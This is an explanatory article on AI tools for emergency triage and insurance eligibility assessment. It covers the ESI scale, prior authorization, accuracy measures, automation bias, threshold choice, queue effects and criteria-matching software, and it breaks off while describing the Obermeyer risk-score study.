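# AI-assisted triage and eligibility assessment in health services, and the risk of automation bias

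## What these systems decide and what automation bias means

Health services and health insurers use software to help decide how urgently a patient needs care and whether a patient qualifies for a service or for payment towards it. In most settings a nurse, doctor or other staff member (the reviewer) sees the software's output and can overrule it. A decision that departs from the software's recommendation is an override. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

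Two invented cases, one of triage and one of eligibility assessment, show the choices a reviewer has. In an emergency department, a nurse records the pulse, temperature and complaint of a 74-year-old man who feels weak. His daughter mentions that he has been confused since the morning. The screen shows a suggested urgency of level 3 on a five-level scale, which would send him back to the waiting room. The nurse can confirm it with one click or enter a different level. In an insurer's office, a clinician opens a hospital's request for two weeks of inpatient rehabilitation after a hip fracture. The software has extracted a few facts from the notes and displays a suggested finding that the request does not meet the criteria. The clinician can sign the refusal or open the full record to look for facts the software missed.

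### Triage and eligibility assessment

The nurse is doing triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care or by which service they should go to. Triage also happens outside emergency departments. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* explains that clinicians in the British health service triage based on what patients report at first contact, increasingly through online forms at a general practice. The insurance clinician is doing an eligibility assessment, which means deciding whether a person meets the criteria for a service, a programme or payment for a treatment.

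Triage and eligibility assessment both ration something scarce, such as a treatment bay or an insurer's money. Both divide a continuous range of need into a few categories, which requires cut-offs. In software, a cut-off is a threshold, the score at which the system changes its recommendation. The European Union's AI Act lists emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare services among its high-risk uses.

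Triage determines when and where a patient receives care, while eligibility assessment determines whether the patient receives it at all, or who pays. Staff usually discover a triage error within hours, because a clinician eventually examines the patient or the patient gets worse in the waiting room. A wrongful refusal may never be discovered, because the patient goes without care and the insurer's records show a closed request.

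Appeals give some idea of how much stays hidden. Carroll (2025), in *Model act on insurer's use of AI*, cited figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, on Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits to older Americans. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed a little under 10% of all refusals. Nobody tested the 88% that went unappealed. The 81.7% success rate can't be applied to them, since doctors presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. Doctors also have other reasons for not appealing. Carroll, presenting for the American Medical Association, a doctors' body that campaigns for tighter oversight of these tools, reported that only 20% of physicians always appeal, partly because they lack resources or the patient's care is urgent.

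### The Emergency Severity Index

An acuity level is the urgency category a patient receives at triage. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four questions for the nurse to work through in order.

The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as assisted breathing or defibrillation. If so, the patient is level 1. If not, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, whether the patient is newly confused or lethargic, and whether the patient is in severe pain or distress. A yes to any of these makes the patient level 2. Level 2 includes otherwise stable patients whose chest pain suggests a heart attack, as well as the confused man in the example above.

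For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the department will use before it can discharge, admit or transfer the patient. Patients expected to need two or more types are level 3, those expected to need one are level 4, and those expected to need none are level 5. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, blood tests plus an X-ray count as two, and crutches or tablets count as none. The nurse then checks the vital signs, and may move an adult to a more urgent level if their heart rate is above 100, their breathing rate is above 20 or their oxygen saturation is below 92%.

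Levels 1 and 2 therefore depend on the danger to the patient, while levels 3 to 5 depend mainly on expected workload. The scale sets no maximum wait for any level, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales.

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than the reference standard, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. The reference standard is whatever the evaluators treat as the right answer, often the judgement of experts who review the record afterwards. Under-triage leaves a sick person waiting, while over-triage is less alarming but takes up a bed or a clinician that someone else needed. Nurses make both errors when they triage without software. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies from 2015 and 2018 that found 59% accuracy in assigning ESI levels, and a later one that found about 43% accuracy on the high-risk question alone. It also describes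 colleagues who press triage nurses to lower a patient's level because the department is full. A fair evaluation has to compare a triage tool with nurses' actual performance rather than with perfect triage.

### Prior authorization

The most common form of eligibility assessment in American health insurance is prior authorization, in which a provider must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. MACPAC, a commission that advises the US Congress on Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes), describes the steps in *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026). The provider sends clinical and administrative information to the insurer, which checks it against its rules and, in a straightforward case, approves the request. Otherwise the insurer may ask for more documents, approve less than the provider requested, or refuse.

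Refusals are either administrative or based on medical necessity. An administrative denial concerns the paperwork or the contract, such as an incomplete form, a service the plan does not cover, or a provider outside the plan's network. A denial based on medical necessity means that the insurer does not accept that the patient's condition meets its clinical criteria. A computer can check for an empty field quite reliably, but assessing medical necessity usually requires someone to read the notes and judge the individual patient. In the United States, a full or partial refusal is called an adverse determination, and patients can appeal it.

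### How accuracy is measured

Research on these tools repeatedly uses three measures of accuracy. Suppose that 1,000 patients arrive at a department, 100 of them are urgent by the reference standard, and a tool flags some of the 1,000 as urgent. The counts below are invented.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Tool does not flag the patient | 20 | 810 | 830 |
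| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom the tool flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are urgent (80 of 170, or 47%). The 20 urgent patients in the second row are under-triaged, and the 90 non-urgent patients in the first row are over-triaged. A lower threshold would catch some of the 20 but add to the 90.

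Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is, which sensitivity and specificity do not measure. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 14%. A tool that performs well in a busy trauma centre can therefore produce mostly false alarms in a general practice.

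In eligibility work, a flag often means "does not meet the criteria". The 90 false flags in the same table would then be people who qualify for a treatment but whom the software has marked for refusal. A reviewer who accepted every flag would wrongly refuse more than half of the 170 people flagged, even though the specificity is 90%.

### Three degrees of automation

How much such errors matter depends on what happens between the software's output and the patient. At the lowest degree of automation, the software only advises and a person decides every case, as in both invented cases above. Real examples from MACPAC's interviews include a chatbot that lets caseworkers query a state's manual on long-term care coverage, and tools that turn the free text of a request into structured data for a reviewer.

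At the next level of automation, the software decides one outcome alone and passes all other cases to a person. Insurers favour this arrangement, in which the system either approves a request or refers it to a clinician, and only the clinician can refuse it. The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed insisted that their tools issue no refusals on medical grounds. One state lets its system issue administrative denials, for instance when a request is incomplete. The system then sends the provider the reason and a request for a new submission. These accounts come from the organisations that run the tools. MACPAC also heard from a patients' advocate who had found a coding error in one state's algorithm that led to refusals for large numbers of people.

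Approve-or-refer systems protect patients from a purely automatic refusal, but the reviewer sees only the requests that the software did not approve. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to expect a refusal before opening the file.

At the highest degree of automation, the software decides without a member of staff looking at the case first. The triage tool in the NHS App, the patient app of England's health service, can work this way. According to NHS England's July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, the tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service (such as a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care advice) or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. Directing the patient is an automatic decision, though the patient can ignore it, while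 informing clinicians is advice, so the same product can operate at two degrees of automation depending on the case.

### How widely the tools are used

NHS England expects the NHS App's triage tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and to be available to every user of the app by April 2028. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reported that health leaders question the evidence base. RAND Europe, which is evaluating AI triage at first contact with the NHS, says that little is known about how services are using it or for whom it works well. The best-documented figure for American emergency departments is that 94% use the ESI triage scale, according to a 2019 study cited by the Emergency Nurses Association. Nurses can apply the scale without software, so this figure shows how large the setting for AI triage tools is but doesn't measure how many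 departments have one.

Regulators in 16 American states required large health insurers to report on their use of AI, and 93 companies answered. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) reports that 84% already use it somewhere in their business. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) breaks the answers down by task. Of the 76 companies that sell major medical plans to individuals, 52 reported AI for approving prior authorization requests and 9 for denying them.

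Those numbers need some care because they include companies that were only planning or exploring a use, and the survey counted ordinary statistical regression models as AI. Humphreys reports that, for models in production, prior authorization came last of ten areas of business, at 29%. The nine companies' answers are also slightly at odds with the assurances MACPAC heard, although MACPAC was asking about Medicaid, and some of the nine may have had in mind software that prepares a refusal for a clinician to sign. Use is likely to grow, since MACPAC's interviewees all expected it to and Medicare's WISeR programme now brings AI-assisted prior authorization into the traditional public plan.

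### Automation bias

Where a person still reviews the software's output, safety depends on that person noticing when the software is wrong. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automation. They add that decision support improves performance in most studies, but that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

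The new errors are of two kinds: acting on wrong automated advice (commission errors) and failing to act because the system raised no warning (omission errors). Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students near the end of their training to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list included one medicine clearly dangerous for that patient. The researchers gave the students an on-screen drug reference and told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check.

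For some patients the system gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. The students prescribed the dangerous medicine, an omission error, in 78% of these scenarios and left out the safe medicine, a commission error, in 64%. Because people also make mistakes unaided, automation bias has to be measured against the students' error rates with no alerts at all, which were 49% for omission and 7% for commission. The faulty alerts therefore added about 29 percentage points to the omission rate and 57 to the commission rate. Students in a simulation have less experience and less at stake than working clinicians, but commission errors also occur in practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of an irregular heart rhythm in a quarter of cases, and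 some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

In the emergency department, the nurse would make a commission error by confirming level 3 after hearing that the man is newly confused, and an omission error by skipping a second check of his vital signs because the screen showed no warning.

A clinician can agree with software without showing automation bias. A nurse may have seen a tool prove right in hundreds of cases, find nothing in the present case that contradicts it, and accept its suggestion. That trust is justified, even if the tool turns out to be wrong for reasons nobody at the bedside could have seen. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes appropriate reliance as confidence that matches a system's actual reliability, so clinicians can rely on a system too much or too little. When the alerts in the prescribing experiment were correct,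 students missed the dangerous medicine in only 8% of scenarios, so a student who dismissed them on principle would have done worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in 10 of them. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the tool at all.

Automation bias concerns how a reviewer treats a system's output, while bias against groups of patients means that the output or the reviewer gets some groups' needs wrong more often. Group bias can occur without a computer. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses under-triaged older patients and patients from ethnic minorities, including one in which Black patients in the US veterans' health system received less urgent ESI levels than white patients. Software can learn the same bias from its training data. MACPAC warns that a model trained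 on people unlike those it will assess can produce skewed results, and that Medicaid patients may have fewer electronic records to train on. The two biases compound when a model rates one group's needs too low and the reviewer accepts the rating.

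## How a triage tool turns patient information into an urgency level

A triage tool takes in what staff know about a patient on arrival and uses a set of rules or a statistical model to estimate urgency. Thresholds convert the estimate into an acuity level, which appears on a nurse's screen, and the patient moves up or down the queue. An error at any stage carries through to the next, and the nurse may see only the final level.

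Tools follow three main designs, which differ in where the judgement of urgency comes from.

| | Handbook rules | Outcome prediction | Questioning the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main input | The nurse's entries | The nurse's entries and past records | The patient's own answers, sometimes photos |
| Source of the judgement | The handbook's authors | What happened to earlier patients | A question set or a language model |
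| Output | An acuity level | Risks, which thresholds turn into a level | A destination, or a summary for a clinician |
| Typical weakness | Facts that no rule mentions | Urgency that leaves no trace in the recorded outcome | Signs the patient can't see or describe |

### Information available at the door

When a patient reaches the triage desk, they have not yet had a blood test, a scan or a doctor's examination. The tool has to rely on their age and sex, how they arrived, their complaint, their vital signs and any records the hospital already holds. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which had large language models (LLMs) compare pairs of patients, used this kind of information from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a hospital in Boston.

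Old records can also contain information that nobody had at triage. The MIMIC-IV data include a patient's primary language and marital status only if the hospital admitted the patient. A model trained to predict admission could learn that a completed language field means the patient was admitted. It would then score very well on old records but fail in real use, because the field is empty for every patient at triage.

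Researchers also have to decide which visits to leave out. *Can LLMs Rank?* excluded visits with missing triage fields and patients who left before a clinician saw them or against medical advice. These exclusions are common, but they don't remove patients at random. Nurses may skip measurements for someone they are rushing to a resuscitation room, and patients may leave unseen because they were given a low urgency rating and waited a long time. A model trained without these visits has less data for learning how to rate similar patients.

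A fact must also reach the software in a form it can process. The daughter of the 74-year-old man in the earlier example told the nurse that he had been confused since the morning. If the nurse types this as a free-text note, a program that checks only a "mental status" field will miss it, although a language model could read it. No software can read it directly if the nurse doesn't enter it.

### The outcome a model learns to predict

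A statistical model learns from past visits for which the developers already have an answer. The developers choose what counts as the answer, called the training target, and this choice largely determines what "urgent" means in the tool's output.

The easiest target to obtain is the urgency level that a nurse gave each past patient. *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (2020) used about 166,000 triage records from two American emergency departments where nurses were trained in the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). At one, a community hospital in the West, nurses put 43% of patients in level 3 and 40% in level 4. At the other, a major trauma centre in the Midwest, they put 57% in level 3 and 24% in level 4.

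Differences between the two hospitals' patients probably account for part of that gap. Trauma centres receive more serious injuries, and children made up 30% of the records at the community hospital but 18% at the trauma centre. Local triage habits would produce the same kind of gap, and a model trained on nurses' levels learns both effects together. The model also has few examples of the most urgent patients to learn from, since only 693 of the records, or about 1 in 240, were level 1.

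Nurses' levels are also often wrong. ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* describes Sax and colleagues' study of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals, in which about one in three patients received the wrong level. A model that copied those nurses perfectly would repeat their mistakes, including any tendency to rate some groups of patients too low. If its developers tested it against the nurses' levels, as *Can LLMs Rank?* does with language models, it would score perfectly despite those mistakes.

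The alternative is to train the model on what happened to the patient afterwards. *Benchmarking emergency department triage prediction models with machine learning* (2021) covers 441,437 adult visits, with several outcomes recorded for each. The hospital admitted the patient in 208,976 visits (47%), while 26,145 (6%) ended in a critical outcome, such as a transfer to intensive care. The same records therefore give a model trained to predict admission eight times as many positive cases as one trained to predict critical outcomes.

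Whether a patient is admitted depends partly on things other than illness. A doctor may send a borderline patient home on a night when the wards are full and admit the same patient a week later, or admit someone mainly because nobody can look after them at home. This hardly matters for planning beds, because managers want to forecast admissions whatever the reason. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, trained a model for this purpose on more than a million past visits. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that adding the predictions of more than 500 nurses did not make the model significantly more accurate. That result is about predicting who will need a bed, not deciding who should see a doctor first.

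Critical outcomes are closer to the purpose of triage, but they miss urgent conditions that treatment resolves. A person with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes and go home the same evening. Because staff acted quickly, the records show no admission or transfer to intensive care, and a model trained on either outcome would learn that the patient was low-risk. Severe pain, which raises a patient to level 2 in the ESI, may also lead to neither outcome.

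### Rules that encode a triage handbook

The designers of a tool that follows a handbook don't have to choose a target, because the handbook already defines what counts as urgent. The ESI's questions look easy to program. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) wrote them out as instructions for language models to follow exactly, in far more detail than the previous section's outline. The instructions set the high-risk limits for a baby under one month old at a heart rate above 190, a breathing rate above 60 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, and they count a procedure under sedation as two resources.

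A computer can compare a heart rate with 190 quite reliably. It has much more trouble with level 2, which covers any "high-risk situation with potential for rapid deterioration", because no field in the record contains that judgement. Developers can write a list of complaints that always count as high-risk, but the list will omit whatever they did not foresee. They can also have a language model judge the nurse's notes, but this introduces different errors. The same study found that language models fixed on the patient's main complaint and failed to take in later evidence. A model that did this with the 74-year-old man would still treat him as a case of weakness after reading the note about his confusion.

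The question about resources raises another problem, because nobody has ordered any tests when a patient arrives, so a tool in live use has to predict them. A researcher who applies the rules to old records can count the tests that doctors ordered, which makes encoded rules better suited to auditing past triage than to doing it live. Sax and colleagues did such an audit, using objective criteria they built from detailed electronic records. Counting tests afterwards also has a flaw, since the tests a doctor orders may depend partly on the level the nurse assigned.

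The main strength of rule-based triage is that patients with the same entries always get the same level, and a nurse can trace which rule produced it. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) describes this kind of triage as consistent, but poor at adapting to varied patients and unable to reason beyond its predefined criteria.

### Models that predict what will happen to the patient

TriageGO, an American tool for emergency departments, bases urgency on predicted outcomes. It grew out of an electronic triage system that Scott Levin and colleagues developed at Johns Hopkins, a hospital group in Maryland. The software estimates each patient's chances of needing critical care, needing emergency surgery and being admitted, then converts these estimates into a triage level.

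Training a model on several outcomes helps it catch urgent cases that a single outcome would miss. A twisted testicle needs an operation within hours but rarely needs intensive care, so a model trained only on critical care would rate it low. A model trained on all three outcomes could still underrate the allergic reaction, which may involve none of them.

Developers often build such risk models from decision trees. A tree divides past patients by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse was above 110 or the patient was over 65, until each branch holds patients with similar outcomes. If 6% of the past patients in a branch went to intensive care, a new patient who falls into that branch gets an estimated risk of 6%. Averaging hundreds of trees makes the estimate less sensitive to an odd split in one of them. Because trees combine several measurements, outcome models have an advantage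 over rules in a case like that of the confused man. His age, weakness and slightly fast pulse could together put him in a high-risk branch, even if no single measurement crossed a limit and nobody recorded his confusion.

Levin's team was responding to a weakness of the ESI. He told Fierce Healthcare, in *Johns Hopkins' electronic triage tool boosts ER efficiency, saves bed hours*, that nurses using it place most patients in level 3, the middle of the scale. ACEP Now reports that the share is 50 to 70% and that these patients have an uncertain course and long waits, while departments often treat less urgent patients quickly in a separate stream. A tool that separates level 3 patients by risk would therefore be useful even if it never changed a level 1 or level 5 rating.

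Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the Johns Hopkins tool should detect less sick patients as well as sicker ones, and put the less sick on a faster track. Moving a patient from level 3 to level 4 can shorten their wait, but it also sends them to an area meant for minor problems. If the estimate is wrong, this is under-triage, which may be harder to notice than a long wait in the main department.

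Within the Johns Hopkins system, the process built around the tool has essentially replaced ESI triage, according to Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. Three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States later tried TriageGO. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes it there as decision support, which helps nurses rank patients but leaves the triage to them. Some of the research on the tool comes from people connected with it. Levin now works at Danaher Diagnostics, as do two of his co-authors on an economic evaluation (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*).

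### Tools that question the patient

Online forms and chatbots work from the patient's own account, whereas handbook rules and outcome models rely on a nurse who has met the patient and taken measurements. The simplest is a fixed form on a general practice's website, which gives everyone the same questions and sends the answers to staff. An adaptive form selects each question based on the previous answer, so someone who reports a headache might next see a question about a stiff neck. A language model can write its own follow-up questions and accept replies in ordinary sentences. Patients can then mention things that no form covers, but developers can no longer list every possible question in advance.

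England is introducing an adaptive tool nationally through the NHS App. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* calls it My NHS GP. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), the tool may ask for photos as well as answers, and it summarises the symptoms for clinicians. Its output is usually a destination, such as a pharmacy or a GP appointment, rather than an acuity level.

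The government bases its case for the tool on one trial, at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients across four sites. NHS England reports that 29% fewer people queued on the phone and that patient satisfaction held steady. These figures measure access to the practice, not how often the tool sent someone to the wrong place. That question is left to the evaluations now under way.

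HTN reports that the national rollout will start with patients in London. NHS England describes the rollout as accelerated, but Pulse notes that the target of reaching all users by April 2028 was already in the government's 10-year plan for the health service. Patients can still contact their practice in traditional ways.

It is less clear how much human review the tool will get at full scale. UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* reported that clinicians will review all of the tool's advice during the trial and can override it. An NHS article on the future of the app also says that AI-assisted triage will include clinical review. But NHS England does not say in its rollout announcement whether a clinician will check the cases that the tool sends straight to a pharmacy or to self-care. Checking every case would use up much of the time that the tool is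 meant to save.

Dennis Reed of Silver Voices, a group that represents older people, warned that patients in pain or confusion might misreport their symptoms, according to UKNIP. This objection is especially serious for triage because confusion is itself a sign of urgency. If the 74-year-old man filled in a form on his phone, he might report only that he felt tired. A nurse at a desk could notice that his answers made little sense, and his daughter could interrupt.

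### Setting the threshold

Whatever the design, somebody has to decide how much risk justifies urgent care. Decision theory offers a formula for this. Suppose a patient has a probability p of needing urgent care. Let C_miss be the harm of leaving such a patient in the ordinary queue, and C_false the cost of escalating a patient who did not need it, in the same units. Escalating is a mistake only if the patient turns out not to be urgent, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Leaving the patient in the queue has an average cost of p × C_miss. Escalation is the better choice when

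p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the hospital judges a miss to be 19 times worse than a needless escalation, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. The tool should then recommend urgent care for a patient with a 95% chance of not needing it.

In a hypothetical department with 10,000 visits, 300 of the patients are critical. At the chosen threshold, the tool has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%, so it flags 255 of the critical patients and misses 45. It also flags 2,425 of the 9,700 patients who are not critical. The positive predictive value is 255 out of 2,680, or 9.5%, so a nurse who follows up every flag will find between nine and ten non-critical patients for each critical one.

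The tool's low positive predictive value, 9.5%, follows from the hospital's own valuation, which counts each needless escalation as 1 and each miss as 19. On that scale, the tool's errors total 2,425 + 855 = 3,280, compared with 5,700 for escalating nobody and 9,700 for escalating everybody. The hospital should keep lowering the threshold as long as each additional critical patient found brings fewer than 19 additional needless escalations. This calculation leaves out the effect on nurses, who learn from experience that most flags are false and may start to dismiss them.

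The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 5 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 5% turn out to be critical. If the model reports 4% for a group whose real risk is 8%, all of them stay in the waiting room although their real risk is well over the threshold. The formula also assumes that the harm from each kind of error is constant. But a needless escalation does little harm at four in the morning in an empty department, and much more when it takes the last free bay. A fixed threshold ignores this difference, while one that rises as the department fills would reinforce the pressure that triage nurses already describe to lower patients' levels when there is no room for them. The ratio of 19 is also a value judgement that data cannot supply, and a hospital that buys a tool with a preset threshold has accepted someone else's judgement.

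A five-level scale needs four cut-offs, and so four such judgements. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool assigns level 2 when the risk of critical care is above 5%. Patients at 5.1% and 40% would both appear as level 2, while a third at 4.9% would appear as level 3. A nurse who sees only the level can't tell that the first and third patients have almost the same risk, or that a slightly different pulse would have changed the tool's answer. TriageGO also shows the details of the patient's visit on the screen, which at least gives the nurse something to compare with the tool's suggestion.

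### How reordering affects the rest of the queue

A triage tool adds no doctors or beds, so when it moves one patient forward, others wait longer. The most careful analysis of this effect comes from radiology, where software flags scans that may show something urgent and moves them up the radiologist's list. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model of such a queue, developed at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these products.

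In this example, one radiologist needs 10 minutes per scan on average and is busy 80% of the time, which is a load of 0.8. In the simplest version of the model, the average wait without software is the reading time multiplied by load / (1 − load), which is 10 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 40 minutes. If 10% of scans show the disease, software with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88% flags about 20% of all scans (9.5% that show the disease and 10.8% that do not).

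In the model, the radiologist breaks off from an ordinary scan as soon as a flagged one arrives, so flagged scans wait only behind other flagged scans. Their load is about 0.16, so the same formula gives a wait of about 2 minutes. The radiologist works no faster than before, so the average wait over all scans is still 40 minutes, and the unflagged 80% must wait about 50 minutes.

Thompson and colleagues report that, in these settings, patients with the disease wait about 36 minutes less on average. The software detects 95% of them, and they wait 2 minutes instead of 40. The 5% it misses are in the unflagged group and wait 50 minutes, which is 10 minutes longer than they would wait without the software.

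In the model, the software can save little time in a quiet clinic, where the radiologist is busy 30% of the time and the average wait is only about 4 minutes. Over-triage eventually harms urgent patients too, because if the threshold is so low that the software flags every scan, the queue returns to its original order and the time saving falls to zero.

Flagging one disease can delay patients with another. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the FDA model to several conditions. In one simulation, software looked for strokes caused by a blocked large artery. Other patients in the same queue had bleeding around the brain, which no software was looking for. The stroke patients gained most when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without a stroke. At that rate, the patients with bleeding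 waited up to 15 minutes longer. More false flags reduced the gain for stroke patients and increased the extra wait for patients with bleeding towards 50 minutes.

The researchers assumed 30 minutes per scan and modelled a single radiologist to estimate the most time that could be saved and the longest possible delays. Both were smaller when they assumed that radiologists finish their current scan before turning to a flagged one, as some do in practice. With several tools in one department, ranking the flags by the danger of each disease helped patients at the top of the ranking but delayed lower-ranked patients who also needed a prompt reading.

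A simulation based on chest X-rays showed a similar pattern with much longer waits. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* reports that the wait for a critical image fell from 11.2 days to 2.7, while the wait for a normal one rose from 7.5 days to 13. The longer wait does little harm if the image really is normal, but an abnormal image that the software labelled normal would also wait 13 days.

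In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) compared 11,252 chest scans from before and after one American hospital installed software that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. The average time to a first report on scans with a clot fell from 69 minutes to 47 during working hours, but only from 45 to 42 at nights and weekends, a drop that could be due to chance. The FDA's model had predicted both results fairly closely. The comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospital over those years, and the researchers had to discard almost a third of the scans because their recorded completion times were later than the reports on them.

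The study measured the gain for patients with clots but not the delay for everyone else. That delay was probably tiny, because the radiologists also read many other images, and the software's published accuracy implies that it flagged only about 0.5% of everything in their queue. The delay would be larger in the invented emergency department above, where the tool flags 27% of patients. Suppose the average wait across all patients there is 60 minutes, flagged patients wait 10 minutes, and treatment takes about as long for both groups. The remaining patients, including the 45 critical patients whom the tool missed, would then wait about 78 minutes.

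Those 78 minutes are long only compared with seeing patients in order of arrival, which no emergency department does. Nurses already move sick patients forward, though they miss some. A tool makes things worse for a critical patient when it assigns a lower urgency level than the nurse would have chosen alone and the nurse accepts it.

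## How an eligibility tool decides who gets a service

Some eligibility tools compare a request with an insurer's written criteria. Others predict how much care people will need and select those above a cut-off. A third kind calculates a level of support from the answers an assessor enters on a form.

### Matching a request to written criteria

In prior authorization, the software receives the patient's documents and the insurer's medical policy. According to *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026), patient records often run to hundreds of pages of progress notes, imaging reports and referral letters, which frequently arrive by fax or as scans. The policies are often dozens of pages long, with nested conditions. All three authors work for Anterior, an American company that makes software for this task.

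In a typical design, developers rewrite the policy as questions that can be answered from a patient's record, and specify how the answers combine. When a request arrives, the software converts its pages to text. A language model finds the passages relevant to each question and gives an answer, citing the passage it used. Ordinary code then combines the answers into a recommendation, so the model only has to interpret the text. A reviewer can see which criterion was not met and the evidence for that finding.

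The request for inpatient rehabilitation after a hip fracture, from the earlier example, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the insurer's criteria (invented here) are:

recent hip fracture AND needs two kinds of therapy AND can manage three hours of therapy a day AND (needs a doctor daily OR needs nursing day and night)

The patient meets all of these. A physiotherapist's letter confirms that the patient can manage three hours a day, but the hospital faxed it, and the software cannot extract any text from the tilted grey image it received.

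| Criterion | Evidence in the record | Software's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent hip fracture | Surgeon's note | Met |
| Two kinds of therapy | Discharge plan | Met |
| Three hours of therapy a day | Physiotherapist's letter, unreadable | Not found |
| Doctor daily | No mention | Not found |
| Nursing day and night | Ward notes | Met |

If the program allows only "true" and "false", it has to turn each "not found" into one or the other, and a blank easily becomes "false". A single false part makes the whole chain of ANDs false, so the screen shows that the request does not meet the criteria, as it did for the insurance clinician in the earlier example.

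A safer program keeps a third value, "unknown". When conditions are joined by AND, the result is "not met" if any condition is not met, "met" if all of them are met, and "unknown" otherwise. When they are joined by OR, one met condition is enough. The ward notes about nursing are therefore enough to meet the last criterion, even though the record does not mention daily visits from a doctor. The request as a whole is unknown because the therapy criterion is unknown, and the clinician should see which fact is missing and which page the software could not read.

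"Not found" means that the software's search did not find evidence for a criterion, which is different from claiming that the patient has "not met" it. The insurer can ask the hospital for a readable copy of a letter if the evidence was not found, but it refuses the request if the criterion was not met.

The difference between "not found" and "not met" matters more as policies add criteria. Suppose the software finds the evidence for any one criterion 97% of the time, and a patient has to meet eight. If the failures are independent, the software finds all the evidence for only 78% of the patients who qualify (0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78). A program that treated "not found" as "not met" would mark the other 22% as ineligible. In practice, failures cluster because one lost letter may hold the evidence for several criteria.

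Some criteria require that a patient not have a condition, such as an active infection. A program that assumes the patient doesn't have a condition because the record doesn't mention it will approve people it should not. But doctors rarely write down every condition a patient doesn't have, so if the program treats all unmentioned conditions as unknown, it will send almost every request to a person. Developers have to decide for each criterion whether the lack of a mention is enough evidence that the patient doesn't have the condition.

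Language models can also find evidence that isn't there. If the physiotherapist had written that the patient should build up to three hours a day, a model that misread the note would count the criterion as met.

### Ranking people by predicted need

Some hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex illnesses without waiting for them to request it. They use software to choose whom to invite. The software calculates a risk score for each person from past insurance claims and selects those above a cut-off. A sick person with a low score doesn't receive a refusal letter, so they have no decision to appeal.

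The best-known study of such a tool, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial algorithm at a large American teaching hospital, using older records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme and referred the others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors for consideration.

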